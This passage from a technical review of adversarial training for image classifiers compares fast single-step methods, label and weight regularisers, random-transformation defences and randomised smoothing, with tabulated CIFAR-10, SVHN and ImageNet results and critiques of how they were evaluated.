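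N-FGSM does not prevent robust overfitting. With a long training schedule, its robust accuracy at 8/255 peaked at 48.48% and then declined gradually, without a collapse, to 36.56%, while clean accuracy rose from 80.80% to 83.18%. GradAlign's robust accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 47.86% to 36.17%. Long runs therefore still need early stopping, but they are hard to justify when the 30-epoch schedule reached 48.12%.

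Wide noise can also stabilise other regularisers. GAT, a single-step method that adds a smoothness penalty to the loss, had 1.25% robust accuracy at 16/255 with its usual noise and 27.87% with N-FGSM's noise and step. At 8/255, where GAT was already stable, the same change raised robust accuracy from 50.98% to 51.80% and clean accuracy from 76.75% to 78.28%. The robust accuracies were measured with PGD, so the robust gains might be smaller under AutoAttack.

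### Where the default noise fails

On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, N-FGSM remained stable even at 24/255, although there was little left to protect. Clean accuracy was 40.16% and robust accuracy 15.30%. Its default settings failed sooner elsewhere:

| Dataset and network | Budget | Change needed | Robust accuracy | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 12/255 | noise widened to ±3ε | 26.13% | 37.65% |
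| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 16/255 | noise widened to ±4ε | 25.01% | 32.50% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 10/255 | step reduced to 8/255 | 30.47% | 44.59% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 12/255 | step reduced to 8/255 | 22.43% | 37.64% |

These repairs worked, but each needed more training runs, which reduced the saving from single-step training. GradAlign was no easier to tune. On SVHN with the Wide ResNet, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for it at 6/255 or above, and many runs ended with a network that gave almost every image the same label.

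Results on ImageNet are less consistent. At 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%, while the random start reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse for the two older methods: the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM remained stable. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds, and the two papers prepared the images differently. The 0.6-point lead of N-FGSM over the random start is therefore weak evidence that wider noise helps at this scale.

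### The collapse as a hidden trigger

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training images and the network learns to rely on this trigger. They argue that a collapsed network treats the FGSM perturbation as a trigger that reveals the correct class. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. This would explain how accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on clean images.

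To test the idea, they added a term to the loss that pushed each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With random-start training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a ResNet-18 ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without this term and 14.76% with it. That fits the trigger account, but the term may have helped simply by making the perturbations more varied.

Other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. A useful trigger should differ between classes, yet the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because the trigger is only a weak component of the perturbation. They also found that FGSM perturbations within a class resembled each other less than PGD perturbations did, although they should resemble each other more if FGSM produced a more uniform trigger.

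The comparison suggested two practical repairs. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images restored collapsed networks, although the collapse tended to return. A more lasting repair was to penalise weights far from their layer's average. Adding this penalty to random-start training at 16/255 gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 74.84% clean accuracy, and all three runs were stable. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty did not prevent the collapse.

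If a collapsed network depends on a trigger, noise might help by obscuring it. Zhao and colleagues report a related effect in images deliberately perturbed to make them useless for training. Adding random noise to these images raised clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%. But those perturbations were specific to each image, whereas the proposed triggers are shared across a class, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

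Zhao and colleagues compare their penalty with the random start but not with N-FGSM, the stronger noise-based baseline. De Jorge and colleagues measured 19.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and 62.86% clean accuracy for N-FGSM at the same budget. Comparing the two papers' results directly would be misleading because their training set-ups evidently behave very differently. GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs but was stable in the earlier paper, while NuAT, another single-step regulariser, did the opposite.

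*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) addresses this problem by running more than twenty fast methods on identical networks with the same schedule, optimiser and augmentation, and no additional data. Differences between methods are therefore easier to interpret, but a method's ranking may still depend on the shared schedule. For instance, GradAlign needed a penalty three times as strong when de Jorge and colleagues trained it for longer.

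### Adapting the step to the dataset

N-FGSM prevents catastrophic overfitting in the usual CIFAR-10 experiments, but *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) is too general in describing it as a method that prevents the problem. Teymourian and colleagues tested it on PathMNIST, a medical image collection, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used a PreAct ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

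| Dataset | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust | SORA, clean | SORA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 74.86% | 1.90% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.38% | 15.52% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The comparison tests each older method with the best single configuration from earlier work, which may not suit PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues report that they also searched for better settings. Either they found none that worked on PathMNIST, or the ones they found performed much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

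SORA starts from random noise between −ε and ε, like random-start FGSM, but does not clip the result to the budget. For each colour value, it draws the step at random between 0 and a maximum α*, which it adjusts during training:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

Here v is a running average that compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If the loss is linear, the slopes are equal, so v is 1 and SORA uses the upper limit of 2ε. The maximum falls to 0.04 (about 10/255) at v = 0.5 and to about 5/255 at v = 0. The slopes come from the preceding batches, so SORA needs no extra gradient computations.

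On CIFAR-10, the maximum stayed at 2ε for almost the whole run, so SORA hardly adapted and worked as another way of adding noise. With this maximum, its perturbations have a mean square of about 1.67ε². On average they move the image by ε in the attack direction, the same distance as in N-FGSM but with less noise. On PathMNIST, SORA kept changing the maximum throughout training.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to perturbations of a fixed size and recommend varying them. Their ablation on PathMNIST supports a narrower conclusion. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.35% without the random draw of step sizes and 45.56% with it, but fell to 17.23% without the adaptive maximum. On this dataset, shortening the step when the loss became curved mattered far more than varying its length at random, although the experiment kept the random start and so does not show that noise is useless.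 The result supports part of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation. Wide noise was enough to keep the loss nearly linear on CIFAR-10, but on harder data the step also had to become shorter.

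## Regularising labels, weights and activations

The noise in N-FGSM and SORA changes the training image. Other regularisers instead change the image's label or the network's activations or weights. Papers often compare them with random augmentation, although several of these regularisers involve no randomness.

| Regulariser | Random? | What it changes | Main setting | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
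| Dropout | Yes | Activations | Share of units switched off | Reliance on a few units |
| Noise injection | Yes | Activations or weights | Noise strength | Sensitivity to small internal changes |
| Label smoothing | No | Label in the loss | Probability left on the correct class | Extreme confidence |
| Distillation | No | Label in the loss | Choice of teacher | Memorising labels the network cannot learn |
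| Adversarial weight perturbation | No, worst-case | Weights, between attack and update | Size of the change relative to the weights | Sharp minima |

### Label smoothing on one image

With ten classes, the ordinary label of a cat image is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other nine. With C classes, label smoothing gives the correct class a probability λ and divides the rest equally among the others, so each gets (1 − λ)/(C − 1). For λ = 0.9, the cat image's label becomes 0.9 for "cat" and about 0.011 for each of the other nine classes.

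The loss is the sum of −target · log(prediction) over all classes. The next table is for a network that also divides its remaining probability equally.

| Predicted probability of "cat" | Loss with ordinary label | Loss with smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.913 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.689 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.911 |

With the ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of "cat" approaches 1. With the smoothed label, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9 and is about the same at 0.999 as at 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't require making "cat" more than 81 times as likely as any other class. This limits how strongly training drives the network to fit an image that it can fit only by memorising.

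Training can use the smoothed label only in the weight update or in the attack as well. Using it in the attack is risky because once the network gives "cat" a probability above 0.9, the attack can raise the smoothed loss by making the network more certain of "cat". Using the ordinary label in the attack avoids this.

### More smoothing for harder images

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proposes smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image. The difficulty d is the share of the first 90 epochs in which the network misclassified the unattacked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The correct class then gets

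λ_i = 1 − (1 − λ) · d_i

With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps its ordinary label, an image with d = 0.2 gets 0.9 on the correct class, and the hardest gets 0.5, all without any random draw.

The main experiment trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and applied each method from epoch 90 to epoch 110. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, an efficient attack that adapts its random starting points.

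| Change after epoch 90 | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 / 51.80% | 85.66 / 54.08% |
| Remove the hardest 10% of images | 86.44 / 52.56% | 84.07 / 54.64% |
| Equal smoothing | 86.96 / 51.99% | 86.32 / 54.02% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13 / 54.03% | 85.36 / 55.19% |

Smoothing all labels equally had almost no effect on robustness, although its average λ of 0.9 matched that of smoothing by difficulty. The gain therefore came from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. An ablation with PGD training reduced the weight of hard images in the loss instead of softening their labels, and reached 53.20% robust and 86.10% clean accuracy. Reducing the weight of hard images thus accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.2 points of robustness gained, and softer labels add the rest while preserving clean accuracy.

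The same paper partly tests whether hard or small-loss images cause robust overfitting. Removing the 10,000 hardest images at epoch 90 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged at 87.27%. These results suggest that hard images are the more likely cause, although the paper ranked images by errors without an attack, not by loss under attack.

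The hardest training images may be only part of the cause of robust overfitting. In a 200-epoch run, leaving out the 5,000 hardest images from the start raised final robust accuracy from 46.07% to 48.81%, closing only about half the gap to the baseline's 51.80%.

On SVHN, smoothing labels by difficulty raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. The paper compares this to gradient masking, and it occurred even though the smoothed labels were used only in the weight update. PGD results alone are therefore not credible evidence of a gain from softer labels.

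### Distillation and learned smoothing

Distillation replaces the label with a teacher network's probabilities q on the clean image and trains the student to match them on the attacked one:

−Σ_c q_c(x) · log p_c(x + δ)

For an image of a cat that resembles a dog, a teacher model may assign a probability of 0.2 to "dog" and almost none to "truck", whereas label smoothing assigns both the same probability.

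The teacher can also cause robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* trained a student with an earlier copy of the same network as teacher. A copy from the best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting, while a copy from the overfitted last checkpoint made it worse. Students overfitted most when the teacher was confident about robustly unlearnable images, so the paper recommends comparing teachers by the entropy of their predictions on those images, −Σ q_c log q_c. The entropy is 2.30 for a teacher that considers all ten classes equally likely, but 0.08 for one that gives a single class 99% and divides the rest equally. Higher entropy on the unlearnable images predicts a more robust student.

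Learned smoothing (Chen et al., 2020) combines weight averaging with two teachers. In the hard-example paper's comparison on Wide ResNet-28-10, it reached 88.28% clean accuracy and 53.49% robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, against 87.19% and 51.80% for PGD training. The gain in clean accuracy matters because early stopping gives up some of the clean accuracy that longer training would bring, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out. However, this comparison supposedly used 200 epochs, yet its baseline figures are identical to those from the 110-epoch experiment, so the two models may not have been trained for the same number of epochs.

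### Adversarial weight perturbation

The method of Wu and colleagues in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a maximum over the weights to the usual objective:

min_θ max_v average over images of [ max_δ L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ in every layer l

After the attack on the images, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. It computes the update at these perturbed weights, then applies it to the original weights. Each layer can move by at most a fraction γ of its weight norm, so for γ = 0.005, a layer with norm 20 can move by at most 0.1. Rescaling the layers therefore does not change how much the perturbation can increase the loss.

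Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.60 under the worst weight perturbation, and another has a loss of 0.12 that rises to 0.20. Ordinary adversarial training would select the first set, while weight perturbation would select the second, which lies in a flatter region. Random noise of the same length would raise the loss much less, as it does when added to images. With ten-step PGD, weight perturbation needs about twelve gradient computations per image instead of eleven.

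*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects the best published or reproduced results for many methods on a PreAct ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 83.50 / 49.89% | 57.26 / 25.83% |
| Learned smoothing, including weight averaging | 84.06 / 49.82% | 57.17 / 25.66% |
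| Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.11 / 50.09% | 54.10 / 25.16% |

Early-stopped PGD training of this network on CIFAR-10 reached 47.63% robust and 83.43% clean accuracy in Tack and colleagues' experiments, and 48.21% robust and 82.50% clean accuracy in Li and Spratling's. All three methods therefore seem to improve robust accuracy by about two points over early stopping.

But weight averaging alone achieves this, so little of the effect on this network can be attributed to the two teachers in learned smoothing. Weight perturbation is no more robust than averaging on CIFAR-100, and its clean accuracy is two to three points lower on both datasets. The figures come from different papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

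### Dropout

Dropout multiplies each activation h by a random factor:

h′ = m · h / (1 − r), where m is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise

For r = 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes either 0 or 4, and its average stays at 2. A network that has memorised an image through a few units loses some of them at each step, so it has to spread what it learns over more units.

Dropping the same units throughout an attack avoids noisy gradients, but the attack finds a perturbation for only one thinned network. If the dropped units change at every step, the attack targets the average network.

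Dropout's effect on robust overfitting is hard to judge because Rice and colleagues did not include dropout among the remedies they compared, and the hard-example and *Robust Alignment* papers also leave it out of their method comparisons.

### Noise in weights and activations

Parametric noise injection, which Rakin, He and Fan proposed in 2018, lets the network learn how much noise to use. For a weight w it has the form

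w′ = w + α · s · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise, s is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and α is a learned strength. The same formula can apply to activations.

The learned noise strength α is hard to interpret during adversarial training. Noise makes classification harder, which should drive α towards zero, but it also disrupts the attack's gradient. Training may therefore keep α above zero because the noise weakens the training attack, rather than because it makes the decision boundary more robust. If the noise stays on during evaluation, it disrupts the test attack's gradient too, so an advantage over plain adversarial training under ordinary PGD is weak evidence for the method.

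Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether the direction of the noise matters. They used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the network normally and record the activations of its second convolutional layer for clean and attacked images.
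2. Compute the covariance matrix of the differences between them.
3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, scaled to a chosen strength.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images for ten epochs.

If attacks tend to raise two activations together, this structured noise also moves them together, whereas independent noise moves each separately. The following accuracies are for an attack budget of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 41 colour levels.

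| Noise in the layer | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% |
| Independent, equal strength | 4% | 59% |
| Independent, strength set for each unit | 8% | 71% |
| Structured | 33% | 75% |

Structuring the noise made a large difference under Auto-PGD but hardly any under the gradient-free Square Attack. The paper's text gives 55% for structured noise under Auto-PGD at almost the same budget, but this figure appears to be for a budget of 0.10.

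Standard adversarial training was still clearly better, reaching 74% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise. Preble and colleagues do not give clean accuracies for this pair, but they report that stronger noise lowered clean accuracy. Adversarial training also had an advantage in this comparison because it could adjust every weight, while the noisy network retrained only its later layers. The study did not test adding structured noise to adversarial training.

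The covariance could also come from the network's response to Gaussian input noise instead of an attack. Under Auto-PGD with a budget of 0.18, noise modelled this way gave 33% accuracy, while noise modelled on Auto-PGD gave 25%. At a budget of 0.04, the accuracies were 69% and 72%, respectively.

### What is random in RegMix and Robust Alignment

Despite its name, the method that Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, propose does not mix images. It builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast form of adversarial training that pulls together the network's predictions at the start and end of the attack. RegMix replaces the squared distance between them with KL divergences and adds a term for the clean image:

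α · KL(p_end, p_start) + β · KL(p_start, p_end) + γ · KL(p_end, p_clean)

On CIFAR-10 the weights are 50, 20 and 20. The two opposite divergences have unequal weights, which are meant to make agreement in one direction the main objective.

Only the starting perturbation might be random. Liu and Ojha describe it as random in some places and as based on perturbations from earlier epochs in others. Their ablation compares the loss with and without the clean-image term, so it does not measure the effect of randomness.

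On a ResNet-18, FGSM-PGK had 81.58% clean and 49.51% AutoAttack accuracy. The two opposite divergences gave 81.43% and 49.73%, and adding the clean-image term gave 80.08% and 49.86%. The full method therefore lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.35 points of AutoAttack accuracy. Increasing the TRADES weight gains far more robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost.

The benefit was clearer on Wide ResNet-34-10, where FGSM-PGK's robust accuracy fell from 52.36% to 40.25% between its best and last checkpoints, and its clean accuracy fell from 81.27% to 66.07%. RegMix stayed at 53.04% robust and 83.43% clean accuracy. Liu and Ojha also claim better protection against attacks larger than the training budget. At 16/255, their full method is more accurate than FGSM-PGK under ten-step PGD (49.42% vs. 48.17%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (34.59% vs. 34.81%).

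*Robust Alignment* has a more substantial random part. For each image x, it draws two random crops and flips, x₁ and x₂, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions x₁′ and x₂′. The consistency term is

JS( p(b · x₁′ + (1 − b) · x₂′), b · p(x₁) + (1 − b) · p(x₂) )

The proportion b comes from a Beta(0.75, 0.75) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. Both versions show the same image, so the blend keeps that image's label, unlike in MixUp. The term encourages predictions to change gradually as the blend shifts from one version to the other.

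The other part of the method is deterministic. If an attack with a tenth of the budget can make the network misclassify an image it otherwise gets right, training uses that weaker attack on the image. Wang and colleagues found that weakening the attack on these boundary images hardly affected the network's robustness, whereas weakening it on the other images seriously reduced robustness. However, there are presumably many more of the other images, so weakening the attack on them removes far more adversarial training.

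| Training on CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92 / 46.74% | 87.49 / 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62% | 85.35 / 51.88% |
| Consistency loss of Tack and colleagues | 83.42 / 47.72% | 86.90 / 50.83% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69 / 47.94% | 87.54 / 51.76% |

On the ResNet-18, the lead over the older consistency loss is within the variation between runs. On the wide network, the lead is 0.6 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in robust accuracy. In the ablation, the weaker attacks and the blending term both raise clean and robust accuracy. The ablation does not compare a random b with a fixed one, so the randomness of the proportion may contribute nothing.

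### Which regularisers add to augmentation

The evidence for a combined benefit is strongest for augmentation with weight perturbation. DAJAT improved both clean and robust accuracy over a baseline that already used weight perturbation. Augmentation evidently adds a benefit that weight perturbation does not, especially on clean images, where weight perturbation tends to reduce accuracy. However, DAJAT changes more than the augmentation, so some of the gain may come from its other changes.

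Smoothing by difficulty combines well with weight averaging. In the hard-example paper's 200-epoch comparison, averaging raised the method's robust accuracy from 53.98% to 55.91% and its clean accuracy from 86.17% to 87.14%. Smoothing by difficulty overlaps more with weight perturbation. When the two were combined, the smoothing added only 0.55 points of robust accuracy, half its gain on TRADES alone, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Learned smoothing already includes weight averaging, so adding it again should help little.

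Equal label smoothing probably duplicates part of MixUp and CutMix. A CutMix patch that covers a tenth of the image also leaves 0.9 on the main class, but it gives the rest to a class that is visible in the image. Smoothing by difficulty is less redundant in principle, because CutMix softens easy and hard labels alike. Robust Alignment and the consistency loss of Tack and colleagues are better treated as alternatives, because both compare two attacked versions of the same image.

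The only direct test of activation noise did not use adversarial training. In that test, Preble and colleagues found that combining Gaussian noise on the input with structured noise in the network gave more robustness than either alone, particularly against strong attacks.

If an augmentation and a regulariser have not been tested together, four early-stopped runs can show whether their gains add up on a given network: the baseline, the augmentation alone, the regulariser alone, and both. If the augmentation alone raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points and the regulariser alone by 1.5, a joint gain near 3.5 means they work independently, while one near 2.0 means the regulariser repeats what the augmentation already does.

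## Keeping the randomness when the model makes predictions

Crops, CutMix and N-FGSM noise are applied only during training. The trained network is deterministic, so an attacker who has the weights can compute the exact gradient. Other defences also use randomness at prediction time, combining the predictions for several random versions of each input. Random transformation defences use operations such as crops and colour changes, while randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise and can be used to prove that no small perturbation changes the combined prediction.

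### Why the attack has to average over the draws

Suppose a model mirrors a symmetrical two-pixel image with a probability of 50% and averages its results over both versions. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score, so a negative average margin means a wrong answer. An attacker can change the left pixel by a and the right pixel by b, each by at most 1, which gives these margins:

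- Unmirrored: 0.4 − 3a + 2b
- Mirrored: 0.4 + 2a − 3b

| Attack | a | b | Unmirrored | Mirrored | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the mirroring | +1 | −1 | −4.6 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Averages the gradients | +1 | +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The attack that ignores the mirroring sharply lowers the margin on one version but raises it on the other, so the average margin stays the same and an evaluator would count the image as robust. The margin's gradients for the two versions are (−3, 2) and (2, −3), which average to (−0.5, −0.5). An attacker who follows the average gradient raises both pixels and fools the model on both versions.

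When there are many possible transformations, Expectation Over Transformation estimates the average gradient from n random draws. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between draws. In the example, s is 2.5, five times the size of the average gradient, so the standard error is 0.79 with ten draws and 0.25 with a hundred. With a single draw, an attack that uses only the gradient's signs always moves the two pixels in opposite directions, and its steps tend to cancel. It raises both pixels in 25% of steps with ten draws and in 94% with a hundred.

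Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) saw the same effect in networks that label every pixel of an image, reported in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. Transforming the input made these networks much more robust to attacks prepared without knowledge of the transformation, but the improvement was "rather marginal" against attacks designed to account for it.

### Retesting the Barrage of Random Transforms

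In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies many image transformations in random order. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so for their test attack they trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient.

Sitawarin and colleagues checked whether these imitations were good enough. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt BaRT on ImageNette with ten transformations per image. They then attacked it with forty-step PGD at a budget of 16/255. All the attacks averaged over random draws and differed only in how they obtained the gradient.

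| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Treats each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever an exact gradient exists | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitations gave a weaker attack than pretending that the transformations did nothing. One reason is that each pixel of an imitation's output can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a crop from an image 224 pixels wide moves pixels much further. The imitation networks had also trained only on untransformed images, and in a chain of ten transformations one poor gradient can spoil the rest.

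Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend using only differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can compute exact gradients. Defenders seem to lose little by this, because leaving out the non-differentiable ones barely changed accuracy under the strongest attack. The experiment used a rebuilt model, so it does not establish how robust the original BaRT was, but it shows that the original test was too weak.

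### A stronger attack on a tuned defence

BaRT might simply have used poorly chosen transformations. To rule this out, Sitawarin and colleagues automatically searched over 33 differentiable ones, tuning how often or how strongly each applied. The resulting ImageNette model makes 20 copies of each image, applies 14 transformations from a pool of 18 to each copy, and averages the class probabilities across copies.

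Sitawarin and colleagues improved the attack on this model in four ways. The first changes what the attack averages. Expectation Over Transformation usually averages the loss over draws, whereas the model averages probabilities. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two draws, and another leaves it with 0.3 on both. The average losses are 3.5 and 1.2, so the usual attack selects the first perturbation. But the second does more harm, because it leaves the correct class with an average probability of 0.30 rather than 0.45. The improved attack averages the network's scores first and then maximises the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one.

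They also keep the order of the transformations the same across all draws within an attack step, which makes the gradients more consistent. This alone lowered accuracy under the usual attack from 70.79% to 51.44%. Of the other two changes, one gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and the other combines several running averages of past gradients (momentum).

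| Attack on the tuned model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Usual averaged attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On ImageNette, momentum without the new loss and shortcut weighting lowered accuracy to 23%, while those two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the usual attack was within four points of accuracy under the improved one. So an attack that works well on one dataset can be far too weak on another, even against the same kind of defence.

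AutoAttack, the natural choice for deterministic models, was the weakest attack on both datasets. Its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. With a random model, that misclassification may come from one unlucky draw, and the next draws often classify the same image correctly. The attacker does better by continuing to raise the expected loss.

### Adding adversarial training

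Sitawarin and colleagues then trained the tuned model on adversarial examples from their own attack, with 50 steps per image. They compared it with PGD training and TRADES, both without randomness at prediction. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.10 / 0.00% | 95.41 / 0.00% |
| PGD training | 81.90 / 45.30% | 78.25 / 37.10% |
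| TRADES | 81.26 / 46.89% | 87.43 / 33.19% |
| Random transformations | 81.12 / 29.91% | 89.04 / 6.34% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.69 / 41.30% | 88.83 / 8.68% |

According to the paper's abstract, the combination gives "a large robustness gain". The gain over the random defence alone was large on CIFAR-10, at 11 points, but only two points on ImageNette. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was four points less robust than PGD training and slightly less accurate on clean images. On ImageNette, it was 1.4 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but 25 points less robust, which is a poor trade-off.

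Weak training attacks probably explain much of this. PGD comes close to its full strength in ten steps against a deterministic model, but the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off on the random model. With a fifty-step attack, the network therefore trains on weak adversarial examples. Training with a thousand steps might work better, but it would have taken too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues to try.

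The comparison used only 1,000 test images, which adds sampling error to the variation between random draws. It also does not show whether randomness during prediction reduces robust overfitting, because it used the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and the paper does not report how accuracy changed by the end of training.

### Averaging over a fixed set of crops

A model can average over transformations without being random. Yao and colleagues always used the same crops, so an attacker could compute the exact average gradient. On MNIST, training on attacks shared across the crops gave a clear gain, but augmentation alone did not.

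Yao and colleagues report a similar gain on CIFAR-10 with eight crops, where accuracy under seven-step PGD rose from 49.7% to 54.4% and clean accuracy from 87.3% to 87.9%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the abstract gives it as 3.7 points rather than 4.7, and another table gives the baseline as 47.3%. They did not test augmentation alone on CIFAR-10, so the finding that it does not help comes only from MNIST.

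Most of the CIFAR-10 gain seems to come from the training. Accuracy with a single crop was between 52.6% and 54.1%, only slightly below the 54.4% for all eight together. A user could therefore train with shared attacks and predict from a single crop, which would avoid the extra computation of repeated predictions.

The type of transformation mattered less than its strength. Four rotations of at most 4 degrees also reached 54.4%, but rotations of up to 30 degrees gave little benefit. These results predate AutoAttack. Under twenty-step PGD, the cropping model had 50.3% robust accuracy and 87.7% clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had reported 49.1% and 88.6% for TRADES with a weight of 1 on a different network, so the method may offer no better trade-off than TRADES.

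### From a majority vote to a certified radius

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each group of transformations separately. Robust accuracy was highest with noise, at 8.35%, and fell to zero with blurring, colour changes or edge detection. Noise also has a theoretical advantage because it can be used to prove that a model's answer is stable.

Randomised smoothing turns any network into a voter. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

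R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the winner. Here p_A is the winning class's share of the votes over all possible noise, p_B is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This is larger than the ℓ2 budget of about 0.50 in earlier experiments, but much smaller than the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires, since that budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To certify that length with the same noise, the top class would need more than 99.97% of the votes.

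The proof for two classes uses the worst network that gives the winning class a share p of the votes. That network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the perturbation moves the image a distance d towards the boundary, the winning class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Since no other network with the same initial share can do worse, the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network's architecture or training.

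The true vote shares are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues use a cautious estimate:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and compute a lower limit for the winner's share that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above one half, use it as p_A, set p_B = 1 − p_A and compute R. Otherwise, abstain.

In the example, a 90% share of the vote would certify a radius of about 0.63 with 100,000 votes but only 0.56 with 1,000. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

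The network still has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with Gaussian noise of the same strength. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that noise in training gave hardly any protection. Here the protection comes from the vote, and training only makes the majority larger. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed network classified 67% of clean images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The second figure is the certified accuracy at that radius. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it is a lower limit on robustness.

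### Adversarially training the smoothed classifier

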